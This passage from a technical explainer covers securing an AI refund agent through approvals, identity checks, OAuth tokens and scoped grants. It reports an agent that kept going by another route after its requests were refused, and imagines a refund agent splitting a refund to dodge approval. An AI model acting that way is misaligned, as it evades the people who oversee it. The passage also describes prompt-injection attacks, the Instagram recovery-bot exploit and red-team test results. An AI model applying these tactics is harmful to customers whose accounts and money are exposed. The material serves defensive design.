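For the $180 request, the screen should show the amount, the requested gift card, the original bank card payment and the shop's rule on refund destinations. It should also show how the customer proved their identity, what other refunds they have had, and the pending email change, preferably in one sentence, such as "The code for this gift card would go to an address the customer asked to add four minutes ago." These facts should come from the shop's records, because an agent compromised by prompt injection may describe its own request misleadingly. Reviewers should be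 equally cautious about the justification that Stripe lets a program attach to an approval request. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a fresh check if any input changes after the review. Otherwise a reviewer could approve a $180 refund to a bank card and the shop could send it to a gift card.

### Why frequent requests weaken review

The best measurements of reviewer fatigue come from programming, where coding agents ask permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session, but about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

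Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to support a product change that replaces most such requests with an automatic check. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than usual. Still, real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, though most of those are presumably harmless, and reject 39% of plans when Claude shows them a whole plan. The gap suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial question than to a stream of small ones, though plans may just give them more to disagree with.

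Human review may also weaken over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest, while their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the increase in approvals. But approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

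Some people stop reviewing approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge the action.

A refund reviewer is better placed to check carefully than a programmer who wants to get back to work, since checking refunds is the reviewer's job. But if inattentive reviewers caught only 5% of wrong refunds, then by the formula, reviewing refunds below $4,000 would cost more than it saved. A shop that lowers its review threshold from $250 to $50 because it is worried about large errors will send its staff many more requests, nearly all of them legitimate, and may catch fewer of those errors.

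The shop can at least measure the problem by slipping a few known bad requests into the queue, with the payment disabled, and counting how many its staff approve. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. Having one person judge related requests together, such as the gift card and the email change, should help too. The shop could also have a second language model judge whether each proposed action follows policy and send only the doubtful cases to staff. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study and did no worse as sessions grew longer. But those commands were obviously dangerous, and a well-prepared false refund claim looks much like a true one.

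### While the request waits

When an agent uses its key to attempt an action that needs approval, Stripe returns an `approval_required` error and files a request for review, and no money moves. The model receives the error as text and must respond to it, and a bad response can defeat the purpose of requiring approval.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an interviewee who refused several of an agent's requests. The agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. A refund agent could do the same while trying to help a customer. If a $180 refund to a gift card needs approval but the agent may refund up to $100 on its own, it might offer two refunds of $90, and the order cap would allow both. While a request is pending, the system should therefore freeze every other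 refund on that order, as well as the email change.

Companies sometimes want a blocked agent to look for another route. When Anthropic's automatic check blocks a command, its coding agent usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. The Shopify developer proposed a similar rule for refunds, where a run of errors pauses the agent and brings in a person. For payments, a single refusal might be enough reason to stop.

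While a refund is waiting for approval, the agent can answer other questions with its read-only tools. It should tell the customer that a member of staff is reviewing the refund and when to expect an answer, without implying that it will be approved. The shop's software should store the exact refund under review and pay that one if staff approve it. It should also store the date of the request and use that date to check the 30-day window. Otherwise, a refund requested on day 20 but reviewed on day 31 would be rejected because of the shop's delay. If nobody responds by the deadline, the software should send the case to a person who can take it over. It should not approve the refund automatically, because customers could then avoid review by sending requests when the office is closed.

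### Handing the conversation to a person

In an approval, a staff member decides on one action while the agent keeps talking to the customer, whereas in a hand-off the staff member takes over the conversation. Patel recommends a hand-off when a case is high-risk, high-value, emotional, ambiguous or sensitive under company policy. Customers who ask for a person should also get one.

The person taking over needs the conversation, the result of the identity check, and a list of what the agent has done, promised or left pending. The agent's permission to make changes on that case should end when the person takes over, so that they don't both pay the $180.

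California has turned part of this into law. The governor signed Assembly Bill 1609 on September 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. It does not cover a service if the provider offers a free version. The law uses "customer service agent" to mean a human, not an AI agent.

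During its regular business hours, a covered business must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. An ordinary phrase or menu choice is enough. The business must then make a good faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes of the request, or
- give the customer a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will call or connect with them.

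When a customer asks for a person, the business may have one respond the next day. After the first connection, it must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. It must not present a chatbot as human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person would probably be misled. The duty to provide a route to a person applies however simple or advanced the software is, so it covers phone menus as well as AI agents.

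The law has broad exceptions. The 15-minute target does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Businesses do not have to add a channel they did not offer on January 1, 2027, and those without telephone support do not have to add it if customers can promptly reach a person another way. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies, lines reserved for staff or other businesses, and telephone and water services that comply with certain state utility rules. It also excuses failures caused by emergencies or unforeseen events. "Commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance count as a good faith effort. Only public prosecutors can sue, for up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. These penalties are small for a company of that size unless the violations add up.

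According to PYMNTS, the software companies Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building hand-offs to staff into their products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. That pricing change removes one small reason for companies to keep customers talking to the AI agent.

The law does not require the person who answers to be able to fix the problem. A covered shop could staff its hand-off line with people who cannot issue refunds, meet the 15-minute target, and still leave the customer's $180 unpaid. An earlier, narrower California law, Assembly Bill 578, goes further. According to *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* (Morehouse, 2026), it requires food delivery platforms to give full refunds to the original payment method and to provide access to a person when automation can't resolve the issue. An agent on such a platform shouldn't be able to substitute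 store credit for a refund that the law requires, even if the company's own list of actions allows it.

New York City has proposed rules under which a business with no specified route to human help would be presumed to be acting deceptively unless it could show otherwise. The rules call for logs that would distinguish reaching a person from joining a queue. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* points out that these logs would not record whether the person the customer reached then corrected a wrong charge. A company can record this by noting, for every hand-off, whether the first person reached had the authority to approve the action that the AI agent could not take.

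## Verifying the customer

A staff member who approves the $180 refund relies on the shop having already verified who requested it. The shop can use an open login session, send a code to a phone number or email address on file, ask for a passkey, or ask questions about the account. Each method proves something narrower than the person's identity.

### What each method proves

When a customer signs in, the shop's server gives the browser or app a secret value to send back with every later request. An open session therefore proves that someone signed in earlier, perhaps weeks ago. The person typing now could be a teenager who picked up the phone, or a thief who copied the secret value with malware.

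A one-time code proves that someone can read messages sent to a phone number or email address. It links that person to the account only if the shop had that number or address on file before the conversation began. Thieves get around codes by persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, by breaking into the victim's email account or, most simply, by calling the victim and asking for the code.

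With a passkey, the customer signs in by unlocking their device with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The device then uses a private key to sign a random number sent by the shop, and the shop checks the signature with the matching public key. The customer has no code to read out to a caller, and a passkey works only on the site it belongs to, so a fake site can't get a signature it could use. Passkeys fail when someone else can unlock the device. They also fail when the customer loses every device that holds the key, and the shop then has to use a weaker method.

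Answering questions about the account proves only that someone knows the answers. Relatives know birthdays, and thieves can buy stolen personal data. The real customer, however, may have forgotten which card they used.

Large companies combine these methods with other signals. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes systems that recognize a user's usual device and familiar locations, and an optional selfie video for people who are locked out. A familiar location is weak evidence by itself because many other people live in the same town.

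The channel matters as well:

| Method | In chat | By email | By phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login session | Works if the shop's server tells the chat software which account is signed in | An email carries no session | Works only if the customer starts the call from the shop's app |
| Code to a contact on file | Works, preferably with the code typed into a separate form | Adds little if the code goes to the mailbox that sent the request | Works, but gets customers used to reading codes aloud |
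| Passkey | Works through the device's own prompt | The customer has to open the shop's site or app | The customer has to open the shop's site or app |
| Account questions | A lenient model may accept a near miss or give a hint | Old order confirmations in the mailbox hold many of the answers | Misheard words give the agent a reason to be lenient |

Fraudsters can forge a sender's email address or a caller's number, and they can clone a voice from a recording. An agent that receives a refund request by email should therefore usually ask the customer to sign in on the shop's site and continue there.

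### Fresh proof for riskier actions

Most shops let an open session cover small requests and ask for new proof of identity before risky ones, which security engineers call step-up authentication. Asking for a passkey before every answer would be safe but very annoying. A session from three weeks ago is enough to tell a customer where their parcel is, but the shop might require proof from the last few minutes for a gift card.

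Changing the email address on an account needs the strictest check, because whoever controls the new address will pass every later check that relies on an emailed code.

A second identity check helps only if it doesn't fail in the same way as the first. A thief holding a customer's unlocked phone probably has access to the open session, text messages and email, so a texted code adds almost no proof of identity. A passkey prompt adds some protection because the thief must also get past the fingerprint reader or know the PIN.

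### Where the agent gets the result

The Salesforce agent that accepted a "very verified email" treated the customer's own words as the result of an identity check. Similar claims can also reach a model through a note on the order that a colleague has already verified the caller, or through another agent's summary that includes "customer verified" but not how the check was done.

The login system should therefore keep its own record of each check, such as "account 4471, passkey, 2:02 p.m., to change the email address, valid until 2:07 p.m." When the model proposes the email change, the shop's code finds the record that belongs to this conversation and makes four comparisons:

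- The record and the tool call name the same account. Otherwise, a customer could prove that they own one account and then change another.
- The record covers this action, so proof given to change a delivery address does not release a gift card.
- The record has not expired.
- No earlier action has used it.

The model supplies none of these facts. It can receive a line of text with the result, so that it knows whether to ask the customer to sign in. If it misreads that line, it may tell the customer something wrong, but the email address stays the same. For the same reason, the customer should enter codes in a form outside the chat. The login system can then check the code directly, and the code doesn't end up in the transcript. (All this concerns the customer. The agent needs credentials of its own.)

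### The Instagram recovery tool

In spring 2026 Instagram's parent company, Meta, ran a recovery tool that lacked one of these comparisons. In March it had begun widely rolling out an AI support assistant that could reset Facebook passwords. It had also started offering the assistant to some people in the US and Canada who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram.

The fullest official account comes from the notices Meta sent to state attorneys general. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska's attorney general on June 5, describes an "AI-assisted account recovery system" called High Touch Support. People who were locked out of Instagram could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. It was supposed to reject the request if the address they gave differed from the one on the account, but it did not properly compare the two and sent reset links to addresses that had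 no connection with the accounts.

Anyone who received such a link could choose a new password. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code from the owner's phone.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, a breach date of April 17 and a discovery date of May 31, 44 days later. The flaw may have been known for longer, since Telegram users had been discussing it since March, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Meta could have checked for reset links sent to addresses not on file, because there should have been none.

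The true total could be higher or lower than Meta's public count. Meta counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an intruder had probably entered. SecurityWeek notes that some of those logins may have come from the real owners, so the true figure could be lower. But *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, based on internal Meta documents, that the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts and breached 20,000 of them. Two-factor authentication may explain much of the difference, since Meta's count leaves out accounts that had it. In more than 3,500 cases, the attackers took over and changed the username.

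The victims included the Obama White House account, the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior official of the US Space Force. Intruders could have read direct messages, birth dates, phone numbers and account activity, although Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had viewed. That information would also help a thief answer another company's questions about an account.

On the day it discovered the problem, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It then made the owners of all potentially affected accounts authenticate again. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that it took 5 to 10 minutes to reinstate her account (*Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). But other owners told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a person (*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them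 Access*).

Reports differ on how quickly the fix worked. Meta announced on June 1 that it had resolved the issue, but this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) mentions reports that takeovers continued while Instagram was already notifying victims. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the hackers said that their method failed against accounts that used two-factor authentication. Even a texted code, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have kept them out. This is hard to reconcile with the technology site Android Authority's warning that users had no real way to protect their accounts until Meta fixed the flaw properly.

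### Was the AI to blame?

In its letter, Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, also told Isaac and Tan that the AI agent was not the cause and that some back-end checks had failed.

Critics blame the authority Meta gave the assistant. "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls," Brian Westnedge of the cybersecurity firm Red Sift told Reuters. The programmer Willison (2026) criticizes Meta for connecting a support bot to the entire recovery process, which let a single request take over an account. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security expert Schneier (2026) expects that Meta has blocked this trick. He argues, however, that many others exist and "cannot be blocked as a class", because chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this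 work.

Some of this disagreement is about wording. The access control that Westnedge found missing and the back-end check that Meta says failed may well be the same comparison of two email addresses. If Meta's description is right, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent the same links. A stricter model might have refused some of the requests, but nobody should have relied on that. Experts told Reuters that the attack was a form of prompt injection. Willison thought it hardly qualified, and if Meta's account is accurate, he is right, because the tool was working as intended and the attackers did not need to steer it away from its instructions.

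However, "functioned as intended" is a weaker defense than it sounds, because it means Meta intended the tool to take an email address from someone who had not signed in and pass it to the password reset system. A password reset doesn't need that input, because Instagram already has an address for the account. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested that the reset function send links only to addresses the owner had set earlier. OpenAI gives the same advice about order numbers that the program already has.

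With that design, Schneier's objection applies much less to password resets. Even if an attacker talked the model into almost anything, the link would still go to the owner's mailbox. The objection still holds wherever the model itself judges whether someone is who they claim to be. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that bots are as eager to help as support employees and as vulnerable to persuasion. Removing the address field would protect the account whether an attacker persuaded a bot or an employee.

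Meta has not explained publicly why this route to a password reset lacked a working check. A common cause is that a team adds a new route to an old system whose checks run only on the old route. The safest place for the comparison is inside the function that sends the link, because every route has to use that function. Meta promised in its letter to repair the check "in the Instagram recovery entry point", which may leave other entry points dependent on their own checks. Perhaps for that reason, Meta also promised to review similar recovery processes across its platforms.

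### After June

Meta said it would fix the email check before relaunching the tool. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a relaunch. An undated Meta product page lists password resets and changes to contact information among its assistant's features, "now on Facebook and coming soon to Instagram", but the page may predate the incident.

Meta has kept automating support elsewhere. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, it decided after the attack to pause one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", and leave all its other products on. *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August the company made a different assistant the main source of help for outside software developers. That assistant answers questions using technical documentation and information about the developer's own app, which sounds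 less risky than resetting passwords.

Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated agents had increased the number of users in the US and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% last year. But Meta had already published a similar figure in December 2025, when it was still testing the support assistant and had not yet brought it to Instagram. Better alerts, device recognition and simpler recovery steps probably contributed more to the improvement than the chat tool that failed. Meta also did not give a starting rate, so it is unclear how many people remained locked out.

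No lawsuit or regulatory penalty over the incident seems to have become public either. An earlier case suggests that victims who sue may have difficulty. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in January a federal judge dismissed claims by Facebook users whose accounts had been hacked, because they had not identified any promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken. The judge allowed them to try again. That case predates the Instagram attack and does not concern the AI tool, and state attorneys general would not have to rely on those terms.

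### Changing the email address in the $180 case

An agent handling the customer's email change could easily repeat Instagram's mistake by sending a code to the new address and treating the correct reply as proof of identity. The reply would show that the person requesting the change can read mail at the new address, which helps catch typing errors, but not that the account belongs to them.

The shop should first ask for proof that does not depend on the new address. A passkey is best. A code sent to the old address or to a phone number on file is weaker but usually adequate, provided nobody has changed that contact in the last few days. Once the customer has provided this proof, the shop should send a code to the new address to confirm that it works. The login system records both results, and the staff member who must approve the change sees them.

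Once staff approve the change, the shop emails the old address a link that reverses it. For a set period, such as a week, the shop sends no gift card codes or password resets to the new address alone. This delay will irritate honest customers who want to spend their gift card, but they can have the refund on their bank card instead.

Verification is harder when the customer has lost access to the old email address, perhaps because it belonged to a former employer. If they still have a passkey or the phone number on file, they can use that instead. If they have neither, the shop can ask the bank to confirm the cardholder, as shops already do for some online purchases. This shows that the customer controls the card used for the $180 payment. It is good evidence for a refund to that card but weaker evidence for handing over the account, since couples and families share cards.

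A customer with none of these should go to a member of staff, who should not be able to skip the checks just because the customer's story is convincing. The shop can notify every contact on file of the requested change, wait a week, and proceed only if nobody objects and the other evidence fits the customer's story. A lack of objections alone proves little, because the account's owner may not be reading those messages.

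If the evidence is still insufficient, the shop can refund the $180 to the original bank card once the item comes back, but refuse to change the email address. The customer then has to open a new account and loses their order history. A shop can be stricter than Instagram, where a refusal could mean someone loses years of messages and photos.

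## Giving the agent its own identity and credentials

After the shop verifies the customer, a program sends the refund request to the order system on the customer's behalf. The order system still has to identify that program and the customer it is serving, and limit what the program can do.

The easiest option is a shared service account, a login made for software and used by several programs. It often exists already and has every permission that any of those programs ever needed. A shop can instead register the agent under its own name, with its own key. For each conversation, it can also give the agent a token that names both the agent and the customer.

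| | Shared service account | Separate agent identity | Token naming agent and customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the order system can tell | Some support program is calling | The refund agent is calling | The refund agent is calling for account 4471 |
| Orders within reach | Everyone's | Everyone's | Those of account 4471 |
| Shutting off the agent | Stops the other programs too | Stops only the agent | Stops only the agent |
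| Extra work | None | One registration per agent | An authorization server and an order system that handle both names |

A separate identity makes the log useful, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can reach. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task. A shop could reasonably give each kind of agent a permanent name, such as "refund agent", and put the conversation number in the token. Registering a new agent for every conversation would create thousands of entries, too many to review.

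The agent also has to prove its identity. Many companies store a key for this in a configuration file, one of the places where NIST says credentials are often left unprotected. SPIFFE, an open framework that Booth and colleagues are considering, can remove the need for a stored key. With SPIFFE, the company's infrastructure checks which program is running and issues it a cryptographic identity.

### An OAuth exchange for $180

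Suppose the customer agrees to take the refund on the original bank card, which the agent may pay without approval. The exchange could go like this:

1. At 2:02 p.m. the customer signs in. The login system gives the chat software a session token for account 4471.
2. The model proposes a refund of $180 on order 8816. The shop's code contacts the authorization server, proves with the agent's private key that it is the refund agent, and attaches the customer's session token.
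3. The authorization server checks the key and the session, and looks up what the refund agent may do. At 2:03 p.m. it issues a new token, valid for five minutes.
4. The shop's code sends the refund request and the new token to the order system.
5. The order system checks the token and the order before it does anything else.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standard, calls the swap in the second and third steps token exchange. The new token might contain these fields:

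| Field | Value here | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The shop's authorization server | Identifies whose signature to check |
| Subject | Account 4471 | Identifies the customer |
| Actor | Refund agent | Identifies the program acting for the customer |
| Audience | The order system | Makes the token invalid anywhere else |
| Scope | Read orders, pay refunds | Limits the operations |
| Expiry | 2:08 p.m. | Limits how long a thief could use a copy |
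| Token number | A unique value | Links the refund to this token in the log |

The authorization server signs the token, so nobody can edit a field without invalidating the signature. The order system checks the signature, audience, scope and expiry. It then looks up order 8816 and confirms that it belongs to account 4471. The shop has to write that last check itself, because OAuth doesn't include it.

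In the OAuth standard's photo-printing example, by contrast, the printing service uses a right that the owner of the photos already has. Customers have no right to pay themselves refunds, so the agent's permission to pay comes from the shop, through the agent's registration. The customer's name in the token limits which orders the agent can touch. Together, these let the agent refund only orders from account 4471.

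The token never needs to appear in the model's input. The shop's code attaches it after the model proposes the call, so a customer can't get the model to repeat it.

If the customer insists on a gift card, staff must approve the refund, and the token will probably expire before they approve it. Letting it expire is safer than issuing a token that lasts two days, because a thief could use a stolen copy for that whole time. Once staff approve, a separate payment program can pay the stored refund under its own identity and log the customer, the agent and the approver.

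A request by email comes with no session to exchange for a token, so the agent can get a token only in its own name. That token should let the agent do little beyond answering general questions.

### The confused deputy problem

Security engineers call a program with broad rights a "confused deputy" when someone without those rights gets the program to use them. The term comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user without access to the billing records entered the name of the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

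A refund agent that can reach every order is in a similar position. Suppose the customer of account 4471 asks for a gift card refund on order 9020, which belongs to someone else. The agent's own credential is valid for that order, so the order system would accept the call, and only the model's judgment protects the other customer. If the agent has to use the token from the exchange above, the order system rejects the call because order 9020 doesn't belong to account 4471, however persuasive the customer's message is.

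*Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes a month of test attacks on two workplace assistants in real use. Both assistants acted through service accounts with excessive permissions instead of using the permissions of the employee who made the request. In threads with several participants, an assistant also leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data.

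Tokens alone may not stop an agent from leaking data it was allowed to fetch. If the agent fetches one person's data and then answers in a conversation that others can read, every token check has already passed. A customer service agent should therefore start each conversation without any text from other customers' conversations.

Instagram's recovery tool was arguably a confused deputy too, since it could send a reset link for any account and sent some to strangers. But a customer-specific token couldn't have helped there, because people who are locked out have no session to exchange for one. Such a token also doesn't help against a thief who has the customer's open session, because the thief's token will be valid for all of that customer's orders.

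### Why "refunds" is too broad

Even for the right customer, the token in the refund example allows too much. A scope such as "refunds" is a short label with no separate field for an order number or amount, so the agent could refund a $900 order that the customer never mentioned. The shop could create a scope called "refund-8816-max-180", but it would need a new label for every refund, and the order system would have to extract the limit from the name.

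An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for structured permissions instead. For the refund, the shop could define this one:

```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "order": "8816",
  "max_amount": "180.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "destination": "original_card"
}
```

The extension standardizes how to send such a request, but the shop has to define what a refund permission contains and write the code that enforces it. The shop also has to record each use separately, because a signed token doesn't change when someone uses it.

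In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out that these finer grants help when the authorization server has information about the agent's assignment and every system behind it can enforce the limits. An old order system might accept only a single key that grants full access. Their design, from the data company Redpanda, puts a proxy between the agent and such a system, and the agent never holds the key.

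The proxy applies two policies. One, set by the team responsible for the data, limits what any agent may do. The other can only reduce that access for a particular agent. The people who build the refund agent therefore can't give it more access than the people who run the order database allow. The proxy has to identify each agent reliably, because an agent that could hide its name would escape its own policy and have the maximum access.

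Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow. In the main comparison, agents with only written instructions exposed protected data or completed a forbidden action in 57.6% of trials, compared with 0.2% for agents using the proxy. They also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% compared with 79.1%. The evaluation left out the human approval and controls on write actions that a live system would need, so it is better evidence that the proxy can protect customer records than that it can control refunds.

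### ToolFence: a grant for one action

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) goes further and checks the individual inputs to each tool call. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and an approved list of tools, but no outside text that could contain a prompt injection. It then writes a set of grants, each specifying a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and where every sensitive input must come from. For instance, a payee might have to match the request exactly or appear in the result of a particular lookup. The agent can choose the other inputs freely.

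Ordinary software then compares each proposed call with the grants. It reserves the permitted use before running the call, so two copies sent at the same time can't both succeed. If a call has no matching grant but might be a legitimate step, another isolated model reviews it and can add a narrow grant.

To see what each condition contributes, the researchers presented 285 unauthorized calls and 227 legitimate ones to four versions of the check:

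| What the grant restricts | Unauthorized calls allowed |
|---|---|
| The tool | 254 (89%) |
| The tool and the source of its inputs | 231 (81%) |
| The same, plus the step in the workflow | 118 (41%) |
| The same, plus the number of uses | 5 (2%) |

No version rejected a legitimate call. The researchers deliberately added repeated calls and calls at the wrong step to the set, so the large drops in the last two rows don't show how common those attacks would be in practice. Checking inputs matters more than the second row suggests. In a separate test with the model Llama 3.3 70B, removing that check raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24%.

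On AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, ToolFence cut the success rate of attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%, though the agent took about 1.6 times as long. ToolFence was less effective against attacks that unfold over many steps and records, cutting their success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%.

The strictest version let through five unauthorized calls out of 285, all from one task in which the user's own request named the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. That low rate understates the risk to a shop, because ToolFence treats the authenticated user's request as a source of authority, and in customer service the user may be the thief. A thief's request for $180 on a gift card could produce a grant that authorizes it.

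ToolFence's design would let a shop fix this by taking the order, amount and destination from its own records, as in the refund graph. The shop would also need to change how the software compares amounts. ToolFence requires an exact match for a value from the request, but a limit of "up to $180" should also permit a $60 refund if the customer keeps part of the order.

### Standards, drafts and products

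Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting AI models to tools and data. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. The June 2025 revision of MCP gave these servers the same role in OAuth as the photo site in the printing example (Auth0, 2025).

The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a program to specify which server it wants a token for, and requires that server to reject tokens meant for other servers. So a thief who copies a token from the shop's parcel-tracking server can't use it on the refund server.

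An MCP server must not pass the agent's token to the systems behind it. A refund server that needs access to the order database must therefore use a separate credential, and a shop short on time might use a broad service account for this. The refund server would then be a confused deputy, even though it followed MCP's rules.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and two of its recommendations can lead to broader access than a task needs. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request requires, the program should ask for all the scopes the server lists. If the program later needs another permission, it should request a token covering the new scope and all those it requested before. An agent that reads orders and then issues a refund ends up with one token for both. Shops can reduce this risk by listing few scopes and keeping tokens short-lived.

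Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six authorization changes in the July revision and finds no fundamentally new concepts among them. This is convenient for a shop that already runs OAuth, but MCP does not build on Rich Authorization Requests, so the shop still has to add limits such as "this order, up to $180".

The main pieces are at very different stages:

| Name | What it does | Status |
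|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Swaps the customer's session token for one that can also name the agent | IETF standard |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Adds details such as an order and an amount to a permission | IETF standard |
| Demonstrated Proof of Possession (DPoP) | Ties a token to a private key, so a stolen copy is useless by itself | IETF standard |
| OAuth 2.1 | Combines OAuth 2.0 with later security rules | IETF draft, although MCP already relies on it |
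| Transaction Tokens | Carry identity and limits along a chain of programs | IETF draft |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | Identifies programs that work across several systems | IETF drafts |
| MCP authorization | Applies OAuth to agents' tools | Published specification, optional |

On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, but it has not finished its work on agents. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens.

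*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft paper on agents by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of the comments and, in October, a blog post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project to demonstrate agent identity in practice was still only planned as of November, and its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments to help NIST draft a project description.

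The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains standards for signing in, told NIST that people and agents expect finer control than current identity systems provide. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, however, finds that existing frameworks can handle simple cases, and leaves delegated authority for highly autonomous agents as a longer-term question. A refund agent that works within one shop, with one authorization server, is probably closer to the simple cases.

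Identifying an agent is harder when customers send their own agents to ask for refunds. The shop doesn't control those agents, and if a customer has shared a password with one, the shop may not be able to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

Companies also sell products for this. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, describes a platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. A shop that buys such a product should still check whether its order system and payments company can read the product's tokens.

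### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat tool that many companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held the tokens that connected Drift to those companies' customer records in Salesforce. In August 2025, hackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft to copy the records without having to trick the chatbot.

*UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the stolen credentials included refresh tokens. A refresh token is a longer-lasting credential that a program uses to get new access tokens, so nobody has to approve the connection again each time one expires. A thief who can use the refresh token can do the same, so a short expiry on the access tokens offers little protection.

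Google said the theft began as early as August 8, lasted until at least August 18, and did not involve a flaw in Salesforce's platform. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Austin Larsen of Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) as saying, "GTIG is aware of over 700 potentially impacted organizations." The hackers automated the copying and searched the data for more credentials, such as keys to Amazon's cloud service. The security company Wiz said that on August 9 the hackers also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift.

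On August 20, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens. Its notice didn't mention that hackers had already stolen those tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google's warning came six days later. A customer who read only Salesloft's notice might have reconnected Drift without checking what the hackers had copied.

Salesloft revoked every connection between Drift and Salesforce on August 20, according to the security company Field Effect. Salesforce removed Drift from its app store, and Google revoked the affected email tokens and turned off Drift's email integration. After Google found that the theft extended beyond Salesforce, it advised customers to treat any token connected to Drift as compromised, according to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025).

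With tokens like the one in the refund example, a thief would have had five minutes of access to the customers who were chatting at the time. The agent's private key would be a more valuable target, since a program needs it to request new tokens. Even with the key, the thief would need an open customer session for each exchange. An agent that can also get broad tokens in its own name loses this protection.

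DPoP would help against copied tokens because the program has to sign each request with a private key. A thief who copies that key too can still use the token, so the shop should keep the key in hardware or in a service that signs requests without releasing it.

### Rotation, revocation and shutting off one agent

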